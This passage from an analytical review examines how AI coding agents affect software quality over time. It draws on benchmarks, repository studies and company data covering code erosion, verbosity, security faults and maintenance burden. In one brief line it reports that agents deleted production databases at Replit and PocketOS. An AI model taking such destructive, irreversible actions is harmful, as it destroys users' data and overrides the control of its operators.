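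Shukla and colleagues recommend at most three rounds in a row without human review. Their data give little reason to think those three are safe, since the average program already had about two vulnerabilities in the earliest rounds. In one case, the model removed a memory function's bounds checks in the first round to make it faster. Even a single vague request to improve working code is a poor idea unless the result is checked.

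When a program fails its tests, the model can repair it or write a new one. If both use the same amount of compute, repair is the better choice when it is more likely to succeed than a fresh attempt. After a failure, a fresh attempt's chance of success is lower than the model's overall success rate, because the tasks a model fails tend to be harder. Suppose a model solves half of its tasks 90% of the time and the other half 30% of the time. Its overall success rate is 60%, but after one failure the task is probably a hard one. A fresh attempt then succeeds only 37.5% of the time, so repair is the better choice if it succeeds more often than that.

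Repair works better than starting again when the failure is specific and the rest of the program is sound, as when a booking function rejects 29 February. The error message gives the model information that a fresh attempt wouldn't use. Starting again makes more sense when the whole approach is wrong, since each repair then tends to preserve the mistake. It also makes sense when several rounds have failed to remove the same problem, or when the only feedback is the model's own opinion. Kadam cites earlier work in which self-repair did little or no better than new samples when both methods generated the same number of programs.

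An agent can easily rewrite a single function from scratch, but not a web shop that has been running for ten years. It can generate several versions of its latest change to the shop and keep the best one, but the surrounding code stays, along with any faults that earlier rounds left in it.

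## How code ages when agents keep extending it

In most of the experiments on repeated revision, the program's job stayed the same and only its code changed. But a project in use keeps receiving new requirements, and each one has to fit the existing code. Suppose the web shop takes only card payments, and an agent writes calls to the card company's service directly into the checkout, refund and reporting code. When the shop later adds bank transfers, the next agent can either add an `if` statement in each of those places or first move all payment code behind a common interface. Both versions pass the same tests, but the first becomes harder to change with every new payment method.

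Programmers call such shortcuts technical debt, because they save time now but make later changes harder. In the earlier model of the defect count, *n*, the defects that new work adds, and *b*, the defects that each repair adds, were constants. If agents make a codebase's structure worse as they extend it, both should rise as the codebase ages, and the number of errors could start to grow in a project where it had been falling.

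### Agents that build on their own code

*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark of 36 programming problems. Each problem has three to eight stages, called checkpoints, for a total of 196. At the first checkpoint, the agent starts with an empty folder and a specification. At each later one, it receives a new specification and the code it has written so far, but no record of its earlier conversation. The specifications describe only what a user of the program would see, such as commands and their output, so the agent has to choose the internal structure. It sees a few examples but never the tests.

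One problem asks for a tool that searches source code. Its five checkpoints are:

1. Find exact text and regular expressions in Python files.
2. Support JavaScript and C++ as well.
3. Match patterns in the structure of the code, with placeholders for parts that may vary.
4. Add rules for selecting code and automatic fixes.
5. Support Go, Rust and Java.

An agent that spreads Python-specific logic through its first version will have to rewrite much of that code at the second checkpoint and again at the fifth. If the agent starts with a separate, replaceable component for each language, it only has to add components.

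The benchmark scores structure separately from correctness. The first score, structural erosion, measures how much of a program's complexity sits in functions that are already complex. It uses cyclomatic complexity, CC, the number of independent paths through a function, which is roughly one more than its number of decisions. Each function *f* has a mass that also depends on its number of source lines, SLOC:

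mass(*f*) = CC(*f*) × √SLOC(*f*)

Erosion = total mass of the functions with CC above 10 / total mass of all functions.

An invented example shows how a single change can move the erosion score. A program has ten small functions, each with a complexity of 4 and 16 lines, and one large function with a complexity of 20 and 100 lines. Each small function has a mass of 16 and the large one has a mass of 200, so erosion is 200/360, or 0.56. A new feature needs five decisions and 44 lines. If the agent adds them to the large function, its mass rises to 25 × 12 = 300 and erosion rises to 0.65. If the agent writes a separate function instead, erosion falls to 0.50.

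The second score, verbosity, is the share of lines that are either wasteful or duplicated:

Verbosity = lines that match a wasteful pattern or duplicate other code / all lines.

Orlanski and colleagues wrote 137 rules to detect wasteful patterns, such as variables the program uses only once. A line that matches several rules counts once.

### Results over the checkpoints

Orlanski and colleagues tested 15 models with a plain instruction to implement the specification. No model passed every test at every checkpoint of any problem. The best, GPT 5.5, passed all the tests at 14.8% of checkpoints. This standard is harsh because the tests from earlier checkpoints still apply, so one early mistake can spoil every later score. Without those older tests, GPT 5.5 passed 28.1% of checkpoints. It passed the core tests at 66.8% of checkpoints; these cover only behaviour that the specification states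 or shows explicitly.

Erosion rose in 77% of trajectories and verbosity in 75.5%, where a trajectory is the sequence of versions one model writes for one problem. The average number of functions with a complexity of at least 10 grew from 3.6 to 23.7. In the code-search problem, one agent's matching function reached 117 lines, with branches for every kind of rule inside a single loop. In another problem, Claude Opus 4.7's main function grew from 38 lines to 240 over eight checkpoints, and its complexity rose from 13 to 92. The function first used Python's standard library to read the command-line options, but by the end the agent had replaced this with its own loop, with two nearly identical branches for each of seven options.

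Verbosity grew because agents copied code. Duplication rose by 96% over the checkpoints, while the density of wasteful patterns rose by only 0.3%. Most of the verbosity, however, comes from wasteful patterns, which agents write from the start. On the benchmark's public leaderboard, Snorkel AI's *SlopCode Bench*, 24.9% of GPT 5.5's lines match a wasteful pattern and 4.7% are duplicates.

It is less clear whether erosion makes later changes fail. The share of core tests passed fell from 64.6% at the start to 35.5% at the end, and the average cost of a checkpoint more than doubled, but later checkpoints may simply be harder. Orlanski and colleagues found practically no correlation between a version's erosion and the pass rate at the next checkpoint (−0.018), and a correlation of 0.167 with that checkpoint's cost. The number of lines of code correlated more strongly with both, at −0.212 and 0.502.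 A causal test would give some agents their own eroded code at the fourth checkpoint and others a clean version with the same behaviour. The benchmark never replaces an agent's code, because it is meant to show how agents cope with their own earlier decisions.

### Comparison with human repositories

Orlanski and colleagues also applied both scores to 473 Python repositories, sampling up to 30 commits from each.

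| | Erosion | Verbosity |
|---|---|---|
| Agents, average over checkpoints | 0.68 | 0.44 |
| Human repositories, latest commit | 0.34 | 0.19 |
| Agent trajectories in which it rose | 77% | 75.5% |
| Human repositories in which it rose | 53% | 68% |

The agents' code was 2.0 times as eroded and 2.3 times as verbose as the human code. The human averages hardly depended on a project's popularity, so the gap doesn't come only from comparing agents with elite projects. Human code also tends to become more verbose over time, but it is only slightly more likely to erode than to improve. Between sampled versions, erosion grew about five times as fast in the agents' code as in the median human repository.

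The comparison of levels is more convincing than the comparison of speeds. A checkpoint can add a large part of a small, new program, whereas one commit barely changes the average of a codebase with a million lines. The time between two sampled commits can also range from a day to several years. The agents' programs are mostly command-line tools and small servers, which need a lot of branching code to interpret their input. Human programmers working through the same checkpoints would provide a fairer baseline.

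High scores can also result from a deliberate choice. Hugging Face's widely used transformers library has a verbosity of 0.451, above the agents' average, because its maintainers give each type of model its own file and accept the duplication.

The setup also leaves out much of what keeps human projects maintainable. Nobody reviews the code or asks for refactoring (restructuring code without changing what it does), and the agents have no test suite to check whether a reorganisation broke something. The first instruction in the standard prompt ends with "That is all you need to do." The benchmark measures what agents do when nobody asks for maintainable code, so it provides little evidence of the best they could do.

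### Asking for cleaner code

Two other prompts did ask for it. One told the agent to avoid patterns such as very large functions, long chains of `if` statements and single-use variables. The other told it to plan first and refactor at the end. With the first prompt, GPT 5.5's average verbosity fell from 0.32 to 0.21, and its average erosion fell from 0.49 to 0.21, which is below the average for the human repositories.

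However, the prompt names many of the faults that the scores count, so part of the gain may come from avoiding those specific patterns, as with the analyser loops that Kadam tested. With the prompt, GPT 5.5 also produced less correct code, passing all the tests at 18 checkpoints instead of 29. GPT 5.4 had a smaller drop, and GPT 5.3 Codex had none. Across models, the two prompts raised the cost of a checkpoint by an average of 12.1%.

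Neither prompt generally slowed the decline. Quality still worsened by an average of 1.3 percentage points per checkpoint, and only GPT 5.4 with the first prompt ended with better code than it started with. A better start still helps considerably, because at the agents' average rate of 0.026 per checkpoint, erosion would take about eleven checkpoints to rise from 0.21 back to 0.49, and no problem in the benchmark has more than eight. A project that lasts for years would lose that advantage unless someone also restructured the code periodically.

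### Scores by model generation

Whether newer models erode their code less depends on the developer. The table gives averages with the standard prompt.

| Model | Checkpoints with all tests passed | Erosion | Verbosity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.2 Codex | 9.7% | 0.73 | 0.50 |
| GPT 5.3 Codex | 11.2% | 0.64 | 0.46 |
| GPT 5.4 | 10.7% | 0.51 | 0.33 |
| GPT 5.5 | 14.8% | 0.49 | 0.32 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 9.2% | 0.70 | 0.43 |
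| Claude Opus 4.6 | 9.7% | 0.75 | 0.44 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 8.2% | 0.76 | 0.48 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 4.6% | 0.72 | 0.44 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 10.7% | 0.76 | 0.51 |

OpenAI's models improved steadily on both scores, while Anthropic's models got slightly worse. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 passed more than twice as many checkpoints as its predecessor but wrote more eroded code. With only 36 problems and a spread of about 0.2 between checkpoints, a difference of 0.06, as between Opus 4.5 and 4.7, could be chance, but the drop of 0.24 between GPT 5.2 Codex and GPT 5.5 is too large to be chance.

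All these models are now out of date, and Snorkel AI's leaderboard lists nothing newer. Kadam ran the benchmark on thirteen more recent models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, and found that models with higher success rates on DeepSWE, the set of larger repository tasks, almost always had lower erosion scores (a correlation of −0.97). Among the 15 older models, the correlation between erosion and the share of checkpoints passed was only about −0.5.

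This is the best evidence that the problem shrinks as models improve. However, the models in Kadam's comparison range from ones that solve about a tenth of the DeepSWE tasks to Opus 5.5, which solves three quarters, and such a wide range produces a high correlation even if models of similar ability are out of order. The correlation also concerns the average level of erosion, and a model could have a low average and still make its code worse at every checkpoint, as GPT 5.5 did with the better prompts.

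### Faults that stay in real repositories

In real projects, people and other agents can clean up after an agent. Liu, Widyasari and colleagues (2026) examined how often this happens in *Debt Behind the AI Boom*. They collected 302,600 commits with explicit traces of one of five assistants (GitHub Copilot, Claude, Cursor, Gemini and Devin) from 6,299 GitHub repositories with at least 100 stars. For each commit, they ran static analysers on the versions of the changed Python, JavaScript and TypeScript files from before and after the commit. They counted a problem as introduced if it appeared only in the later version and on a line the commit had changed. They then checked whether the problem was still present in the latest version of the repository.

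About 9% of the commits introduced at least one problem, and together they introduced 484,366. Of these problems, 89.3% were code smells, 6.0% were likely errors in behaviour, such as using an undefined variable, and 4.7% were security problems. The most common type was overly broad exception handling, with 41,374 cases. For example, Claude Code added a bare `except` followed by `pass` to the web-archiving program ArchiveBox, the same fault as in the web shop's order function. The project fixed it within hours. In a Microsoft project, Copilot inserted a user-supplied table name directly into a database query, and this possible SQL injection stayed for several weeks.

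The assistants' commits also removed slightly more code smells than they added (439,817 versus 432,748). But they added more correctness problems than they fixed, and about 1.5 times as many security problems as they fixed. Many of the security problems are risky patterns that an attacker can exploit only if they can control the input.

The small gain on code smells may come from how Liu and colleagues counted problems. They counted a new problem only if it was on a changed line, but counted an old one as fixed wherever it disappeared. This rule favours fixes, and a bias of 2% would be enough to reverse the result. The security result goes against that bias, which makes it more credible.

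Of the introduced problems that they could track, 22.7% were still there in the latest version. Age made surprisingly little difference:

| Time since the commit | Problems still present |
|---|---|
| Under 3 months | 21.3% |
| 3 to 6 months | 28.2% |
| 6 to 9 months | 19.4% |
| Over 9 months | 22.8% |

If projects removed problems at a steady rate, few of the oldest problems would remain. These figures suggest that most problems either disappear within weeks or last a long time, although the age groups also contain different projects and assistants. The pattern resembles the earlier example of a shared blind spot, but the remaining problems here may well be visible. Many are probably unused arguments and similar code smells that nobody thinks are worth fixing.

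The number of surviving problems rose from a few hundred in early 2025 to over 100,000 by February 2026. AI commits also increased steeply in that period, so the total could rise even if each commit were as good as before. The increase therefore doesn't show that the average codebase is getting worse.

The survival rate is uncertain. Two members of the team checked 99 problems by hand and found that about 14% were false alarms and that the survival label was right 85% of the time. The error rates they report imply that 48 of the 99 problems had survived, about twice the overall survival rate. A few very large commits, whose problems disappeared together, may be pulling the overall rate down. Deleting a file also counts as resolving every problem in it.

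The largest gap is the lack of a human baseline, without which nobody can tell whether 22.7% is high. Liu and colleagues left one out on purpose, because any sample of supposedly human commits would contain an unknown amount of unmarked AI code.

### Whether agent code lasts as long as human code

*Will It Survive?* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) tested the suspicion that agent code is merged quickly and rewritten soon afterwards. The study followed 648,959 lines from 2,794 merged pull requests in 215 repositories until the end of 2025. It compared agent lines with human lines in the same repository, which is an imperfect baseline. With every pull request counted equally, later commits had changed or deleted 28.0% of the agent lines and 34.5% of the human ones.

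They summarise the difference as a hazard ratio, which compares the rates at which the two kinds of lines change at any given age. The ratio was 0.83, meaning agent lines changed about 17% less often. When every line counted equally instead, it was 0.91, with a confidence interval from 0.69 to 1.20, so there was no clear difference. A few huge contributions dominate that second estimate. For example, one pull request supplied 41.6% of Devin's lines. Neither estimate supports the idea that agent code is disposable.

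In *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?*, Xia and Miller followed code in 182 repositories from May 2025 to May 2026. They too found that agent and human code changed at similar overall rates, but for different reasons. Corrective changes, mainly bug fixes, replaced agent lines at a 46% higher rate than human lines. Agent commits also introduced more security weaknesses than human commits. This finding provides part of the comparison missing from Liu and colleagues' study.

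The finding on bug fixes is less certain than the one on overall survival. In Rahman and colleagues' data, fixes made up 35.6% of the commits that changed agent code and 32.5% of those that changed human code. The same team later varied nine measurement choices in *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (2026) and repeated the designs of five published studies on their own data. Whether agent code needed more fixes depended on how they separated fixes from other commits. Keyword rules matched human labels poorly, while language models matched them about as well as two people's labels match each other. Xia and Miller used rules, with a language model for unclear cases, and report very high agreement with human labels on 100 commits.

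The result on survival held up better. Across 88 analyses, code from agents that developers supervise, mostly Copilot, almost never appeared to change sooner than human code. Devin works with less supervision. In comparisons across repositories, 15 of 22 analyses found that its code changed sooner than human code when they treated every line as independent, but only 3 did once they allowed for lines in the same repository changing together. Comparisons within repositories found no difference.

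Survival is also a poor measure of quality, because a good function may change often as people extend it, and a bug such as a swallowed exception that loses orders can survive for years unnoticed. Gurov (2026), in *Mismeasuring the Life of a Line of Code*, traced 32.5 million lines in 120 TypeScript projects. About a quarter disappeared along with their file or in a large deletion, usually because of a decision about a whole feature, and about a fifth changed in small local edits. The measured lifespan also depends heavily on the counting method. Half of all lines are gone within 1.3 years if a moved or edited line counts as dead, but within 3.0 years if it counts as the same line.

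Xia and Miller measured corrective work, which tests the compounding argument more directly, and they found some sign of accumulation. When a project's share of agent code was higher in one month, the project tended to have more corrective changes in the next, including changes by human developers. The maintenance burden also varied widely between projects. Agent code needed about 6% more maintenance relative to human code for each additional 10 percentage points of changes that a project merged without review. Projects that skip review may be careless in other ways, so requiring reviews might not lower the burden by as much.

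## What repositories and companies show

Most field data on AI and software quality, like the link between unreviewed agent code and maintenance, can reflect differences between projects as well as effects of AI. Teams choose when to adopt AI tools and what to use them for, and their projects are changing anyway. To show that AI caused a change in quality, researchers need to estimate how the same projects would have developed without it.

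The best available evidence on quality comes from comparing projects that adopted an AI tool with similar projects that did not. Ideally, researchers would assign tools to projects at random and follow the code for years. The randomised trials so far have mostly measured how quickly developers finish a task, which doesn't show how the code holds up over months.

### Estimating what would have happened anyway

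The usual method is difference-in-differences. Suppose projects average 200 static-analysis warnings before adopting an AI tool and 286 a year later, a rise of 43%. Over the same year, similar projects without the tool go from 200 to 220, a rise of 10%. The estimated effect of the tool is the ratio of the two growth factors, 1.43/1.10 = 1.30, a 30% rise in warnings.

This estimate depends on the parallel trends assumption, that without the tool the adopters' warnings would also have grown by 10%. Researchers can't observe that, but they can check whether warnings grew at similar rates in both groups before adoption. If they did, the assumption is more plausible. The check can't detect anything that starts at the same time as adoption, though. If a team starts rewriting its product and using an agent in the same month, the estimate of the agent's effect will also include the effects of the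 rewrite.

### Projects that adopted Cursor

*Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) applied this method to 806 GitHub repositories that adopted Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent. It dated adoption by the first commit that touched a Cursor configuration file, and most of the dates fall between August 2024 and March 2025. The comparison group was 1,380 repositories that never adopted Cursor but had the same main language and a similar estimated probability of adopting it, based on their activity in earlier months.

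They predicted the outcome for project *i* in month *t* without Cursor as

*Y*ᵢₜ(0) = *μ*ᵢ + *λ*ₜ + *Γ* · *Z*ᵢₜ,

where *μ*ᵢ covers everything constant about the project, *λ*ₜ covers everything that affects all projects in that month, and *Z*ᵢₜ contains changing characteristics such as the number of contributors. They fitted this equation only to months without Cursor, then averaged the gaps between the actual and predicted outcomes after adoption. Simpler methods can use early adopters as a comparison group for later ones while the tool is still changing the early adopters' code, which can bias the result.

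The table shows the average effects. The 95% intervals follow from the standard errors that He and colleagues report.

| Monthly measure | Estimated effect of adoption | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Commits | +2.6% | −6% to +12% |
| Lines added | +28.6% | +4% to +58% |
| Static-analysis warnings | +30.3% | +18% to +44% |
| Code complexity | +41.6% | +27% to +57% |
| Share of duplicated lines | +7.0% | −2% to +17% |

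Projects added three to five times as many lines of code in the first month, but the increase disappeared after two months. Warnings and complexity stayed higher.

All five measures passed the check on earlier trends. The effects on warnings and complexity were also stronger in projects where the people who edited the Cursor files made at least 80% of the commits. This would be expected if Cursor was the cause, but an enthusiastic developer who began a rewrite with a new tool would produce much the same pattern.

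The median project had only three contributors. Developers in the comparison group could also use GitHub Copilot or ChatGPT without leaving a trace, so the study compares Cursor with ordinary practice at the time, which already included some AI. The study also missed projects where developers used Cursor without committing a configuration file. *A Few Pages of Markdown* (2026) associates committed AI configuration with a smaller decline in quality after teams adopt agents. If that is right, the decline could be larger in the projects that He and colleagues missed.

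### More code or worse code

Warnings and complexity are totals for the whole codebase, so they rise as a project grows, even if the new code is no worse than the old. He et al. therefore fitted a second model that accounts for codebase size and each measure's own past values. In this model, Cursor had no significant effect on warnings, and its effect on complexity fell to about 9%. Most of the extra warnings seem to come from writing more code. The remaining increase in complexity is more likely to reflect a difference in how the code was written.

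A comparison of an agent's code with a person's should hold size constant, but the people who maintain the project have to deal with the total number of defects. That total can grow even if the quality of each line doesn't decline. In the earlier model, the number of defects settles at *n*/(*d*(1 − *b*)). If new work adds 13 defects per round instead of 10, and review still finds half of the existing defects, the settled number rises from 25 to 32.5. If the extra code also overloads the reviewers, so that they find only 40%, it rises to about 41.

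He and colleagues also argue that warnings and complexity slow later work, which would make the problem self-reinforcing. In their model, a 42% rise in complexity reduces the lines added in the following month by about 22%. That is too little to explain why the gain in speed vanished, because Cursor almost triples the lines added in the same model. They suggest that many developers also became frustrated and stopped using Cursor. Consistent with this, projects where developers were still editing the Cursor configuration kept some of the gain.

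### Duplication, refactoring and hidden errors

The most widely quoted figures on AI and maintainability come from GitClear, a company that sells code measurement and so benefits from concern about the trends it reports. Its 2026 analysis, produced with GitKraken, covers 623 million code changes from 2023 to 2026. LeadDev's *Code maintainability plummets in the AI coding era* (2026) gives the main results:

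- Duplicated blocks of five or more lines rose by 81%.
- Moved code, GitClear's sign of refactoring and reuse, fell by 70%.
- Changes to code that nobody had touched for over a year fell by 74%.
- Constructs that can hide errors, such as blocks that catch exceptions, rose by 47%.

These are changes over time with no comparison group. LeadDev also reports that a quarter of all commits in the data were AI-assisted. If those commits make up a quarter of the changed code and duplication in the rest stayed the same, the AI-assisted code would need more than four times the earlier rate of duplication to account for the 81% rise in the total, which is high but possible.

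The same explanation does not account for the fall in refactoring. If AI-assisted commits were the same size as others and moved no code at all, the total would fall by only 25%. To produce a 70% fall on their own, they would have to contain at least 70% of the changed code, and so be about seven times as large as other commits. Otherwise, either much of the AI use went unlabelled or developers also refactored less in the code they wrote themselves. The decline also began before agents were common. GitClear's *Canonical List of Data-Backed AI Developer Productivity and Code Quality Research* reports that moved code fell from 25% of changes in 2021 to less than 10% in 2025.

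Studies also disagree about duplication. A study by He and colleagues found no significant increase, although its confidence interval does not rule out a moderate one. They used a stricter definition of duplication, usually at least ten repeated statements or 100 repeated tokens, so they would miss many of the short copies that GitClear counts.

The rise in error-hiding constructs is easier to believe because overly broad exception handling was also the most common fault in the AI commits that Liu and colleagues examined. GitClear's count would include both the web shop's order function and a function that catches an error for a good reason. GitClear's chief executive, Bill Harding, points out that maintainers then have to work out which is which. He also sees some sign that the growth in duplication is slowing.

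### More code without more finished work

Quality problems should eventually affect what companies deliver. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, studied 718 firms and about 300 million work events from January 2021 to March 2026. They used difference-in-differences to compare firms that adopted AI with firms that adopted it later or not at all. They argue for parallel trends on the grounds that firms vary widely in how long they spend on security checks, legal approval and pilots, for reasons that probably have little to do with their growth.

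Chen and Stratton found that adopting coding agents raised lines added by 30%, commits by 20% and pull requests by 23%. They measured finished work by counting issues, which firms mark as resolved in their tracking systems once the code is in production, and completed epics, which are whole features or projects. Neither rose significantly. The estimates rule out an increase of more than 12%, so output may have grown somewhat, but by much less than the amount of code. The predicted time to complete an average issue did not change, which suggests that issues did not become larger and hide a gain.

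They trace the gap to code review. After firms adopted agents, reviews took longer and drew more comments, and a larger share of changes needed revision. Agents' code may have had more faults, or reviewers may have looked harder at code they knew an agent had written. In either case, review had some effect, because the extra revisions came before the code was merged. Jellyfish, the analytics company that supplied the data, had read an early version more favourably, writing that code quality "doesn't seem to be suffering". It also suggested that teams might spend the time they save on testing or reducing technical debt, which would improve the software without adding features.

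The gains in open-source data are larger, but they also shrink between writing code and releasing it. *Beyond Code Generation* (2026) cites a study of more than 100,000 GitHub developers in which coding agents raised activity by 180% measured in commits, but by only 50% in projects and 30% in releases.

Neither result measures quality directly. A firm could close the same number of issues with better or worse code, and a review queue can delay sound changes as well as faulty ones.

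### Bugs, outages and failed builds

DORA, a Google research programme, has asked software professionals about AI in its annual surveys. It distinguishes throughput, roughly how quickly changes reach users, from stability, roughly how rarely releases fail and need repair. *AI is writing more code than ever, but is it good enough?* (Mackay, 2026) reports that in the 2024 survey, a 25% increase in AI adoption was associated with 1.5% lower throughput and 7.2% lower stability. In the 2025 survey, AI adoption was associated with higher throughput but still with lower stability.

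These are associations in survey answers. Teams with unstable releases may adopt AI to catch up, and people may misjudge their own performance. The change in throughput between the two years could come from better tools, more practice or different respondents.

DeBellis, Storer and colleagues (2025), in *DORA 2025 State of AI-assisted Software Development Report*, write that AI amplifies the strengths of good organisations and the problems of weak ones. DORA's May 2026 report on the return on investment from AI repeats that view. According to DevOps Paradox's *What the DORA AI ROI Report Really Says* (2026), it also describes a dip in productivity during the first one to three months, followed by a rise. The Cursor projects showed the reverse pattern, with output jumping and then falling back, perhaps because lines of code rise while a team is still learning what to keep.

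*The Acceleration Whiplash* (2026), from Faros, which sells engineering analytics, uses records from 22,000 developers to compare each team's two quarters of lowest AI use with its two quarters of highest use. In the high-use quarters, bugs per developer were 54% higher, monthly incidents 58% higher and incidents per pull request 243% higher. Organisations that had strong engineering practices before AI saw the same deterioration.

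The figure for incidents per pull request is hard to reconcile with the others. If monthly incidents rose by 58% while incidents per pull request rose by 243%, the number of pull requests must have fallen by more than half. But Faros also reports that each developer merged 16% more pull requests. The figures probably come from different groups of teams or different ways of averaging, so it is unsafe to conclude that each change became more than three times as likely to cause an incident.

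The bug counts are more consistent, and they suggest that the increase in bugs comes as much from the volume of code as from worse code. Bugs per pull request rose by 29%, but the average pull request grew by 51%. If these averages describe the same changes, there were about 15% fewer bugs per changed line. Faros does not establish whether the increase in bugs would remain after adjusting for size. Larger changes are still a problem because they are harder for reviewers to read and their faults are harder to undo.

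The Faros comparison also has no group of teams without AI. AI use mostly grew over time, so the estimated effects of AI include the effects of anything else that changed over the same two years. Teams in this data completed 66% more epics per developer, whereas Chen and Stratton found no significant increase once they had a comparison group. The two studies used different measures, but such a large gap is a reason to distrust simple before-and-after comparisons, including those that make AI look bad.

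More recent data from automated builds are partly favourable. *Your AI software factory has an inventory problem* (Confident Commit, 2026) summarises more than 22 million workflows from August 2026 on CircleCI, a commercial service that builds and tests each change. The success rate on main branches had recovered from a five-year low, and developers were repairing broken branches sooner, even though teams ran more checks per workflow. Weaker tests could also raise the success rate, but the extra checks make that explanation less likely. Delivery had not kept up with development. Since the first quarter, daily activity had grown by 40% on feature branches, where developers prepare changes, but by only 17% on main branches.

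There is no comparable rate for serious accidents. LeadDev mentions agents that deleted production databases at Replit and PocketOS. Determining whether agents make such accidents more common would require data on how often agents and people carry out risky operations, and how often those operations go wrong for each group.

### AI and human code in the same projects

A comparison within projects avoids some of these difficulties. Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Comprehensive Measurement of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories*, searched GitHub for comments in which developers credited an AI tool, and identified the function or file each comment referred to. They matched 36,855 of these units of code, mostly functions, with human code of similar length in the same language, taken from the same repository before the project's first known use of AI.

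The two kinds of code had very similar structure. The AI code triggered fewer alerts from the static analyser CodeQL, 10.0 per thousand lines compared with 13.6, and about the same number of high-risk alerts. It also had about half the share of duplicated lines, 14% compared with 28%, the opposite of what one would expect from GitClear's trend. Exception-handling alerts made up a larger share of the AI code's total, but because that total was smaller, these faults were not necessarily more frequent.

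AI commits compared less favourably with human ones over the following 90 days. Their files received more follow-up changes, from more people, and took longer to settle. A minority of commits accounted for most of this extra work. However, Mao and colleagues took the human code only from periods when the project's size was stable, to avoid comparing AI code with immature early code. AI commits could come from busier periods, when any code would need more changes.

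Differences in tasks also matter. The AI commits were smaller, touched fewer files and were less likely to come in the month before a release. Developers also choose which AI code to keep and often edit it, so repositories contain only a selection of what models write. *Beyond Code Generation* cites an analysis of 6,000 sessions with coding agents in which only 44% of the agents' code ended up in users' commits.

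This selection may help explain why studies of raw output reach different conclusions. *What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (2026) compared human code with code that several models generated in Python, Java and C. The AI code was generally simpler but riskier, except in C, where the human code had the larger share of serious security findings. Mao and colleagues found nearly the opposite in real projects, where AI code had more high-risk alerts than human code in C and fewer in Python and Java. Whether AI code is more or less secure than human code depends on who used the models and for what, so neither result supports a general statement about its security.

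Harding (2026) examined 2,172 developer-weeks of activity in *AI Coding Tools Attract Top Performers*. According to GitClear's summary, heavy AI users produced four to ten times as much durable code as non-users, and nine times as much code that they soon changed again. GitClear attributes much of the difference to strong developers being more likely to use AI. If so, a company that compared its AI users with everyone else would attribute to the tool some of the difference that came from skill.

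The label "AI" also covers very different tools. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) followed 26,283 merged pull requests for 90 days and found that, on several measures, quality and maintenance differed more among the five agents than between agents and humans. An average for all agents can therefore change when developers switch agents, even if no agent's code gets better or worse.

### Why the training loop stays out of sight

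All these studies compare code written with and without AI tools, or with more and less of them. To detect the training loop, researchers would need to compare models that learned from different amounts of model-written code. Developers of leading models don't publish those amounts, and a new model becomes available to nearly all projects at once. In the Cursor study, *λ*ₜ removes whatever affects all projects in the same month. If a new model made every project's code slightly worse, *λ*ₜ would remove part of that effect, and the rest would look like an ordinary effect of adopting Cursor.

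Researchers could instead measure the effect of adoption in successive years. But the effect might be larger in 2026 than in 2024 because agents had more freedom or because less careful teams had begun to use them. A smaller effect might mean that better training had outweighed any harm from model-written data. The existing studies are also early. Most of the Cursor projects adopted the tool before agents had added much code to public repositories, so the models they used could not have learned much from that code.

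A company could test this directly by training two otherwise identical models, one with model-written code and one without, and assigning them at random to its development teams without telling the teams which one they had. It would then count the faults in each group's code over the following year. Only an organisation that controls both the training data and the tool could run this test.

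## Whether newer models write better code and repair older code

Until someone runs that test, released models are the main evidence about the training loop. Each generation has been better at programming than the last, even though code written by earlier models was already public. That would be unlikely if the loop ruined models.

### What steady progress rules out

Let *G* be the improvement from one model generation to the next due to everything except model-written public code, and *H* the harm from that code. Users see only *G* − *H*. If a model solves 50% of a set of tasks and its successor solves 65%, *G* and *H* may have been 15 and 0 points, or 25 and 10.

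A rising score therefore rules out a collapse like the one Song's team produced in small models, because such a collapse would outweigh everything developers do to improve their models. AI-written code in the training data could still do some harm that those improvements hide.

The gains have been large. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) gives METR's latest estimates of models' time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. On METR's tasks, which are mostly software, the time horizon doubles about every 3.6 months. It was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

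The speed of this trend is more certain than its level. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated the trend with the uncertainty in the human working times included, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But a systematic error in those times, as large as the spread between individual people, would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3, so the 27-hour horizon could be 12 or 62 hours.

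Progress has also sped up while the amount of model-written code was growing. If *H* had grown quickly and nothing else had changed, progress would have slowed. But developers expanded reinforcement learning over the same period, so a larger *G* could have hidden a larger *H*. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* locates the acceleration mainly in programming and mathematics, where a computer can easily check the answer and reinforcement learning works well.

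Time horizons are also a poor measure of the harm that theorists predict, because a model that could no longer use a rare library, or that had started to swallow exceptions, could still finish most tasks with checkable answers. Models have improved less at work that needs judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful. Newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 reached "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

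### Thirteen current models on four measures

In October 2026, Kadam compared thirteen models: three leading closed models (Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon), seven leading open-weight models and three weaker open models. Kadam measured capability by the share of programming contest problems each model solved in a single attempt. The contests were held after 1 July 2026, so none of the models could have seen the problems in training. The table shows how closely other measures followed capability. A correlation near 1 or −1 means a close relationship, and one near 0 means almost none.

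| Measure | What it counts | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| Maintainability | Analyser issues per thousand lines | −0.96 |
| Maintainability | Rating by a judge model | 0.90 |
| Security | Analyser security issues per thousand lines | −0.97 |
| Security | Short programs that both work and are secure (CWEval) | 0.95 |
| Security | Web back ends that both work and withstand attacks (BaxBench) | 0.97 |
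| Efficiency | Instructions executed, against reference solutions (EvalPerf) | 0.22 |
| Efficiency | Running time, against other solutions (Mercury) | 0.15 |

More capable models wrote cleaner and safer code without being asked to, but not faster code. On tasks in whole repositories, though, models that completed more of the DeepSWE tasks also did better on GSO and SWE-fficiency, two benchmarks in which an agent must make existing software faster, with correlations of 0.95 and 0.98. Stronger models can apparently write faster code than they do by default, so a team that wants fast code has to ask for it and measure the result.

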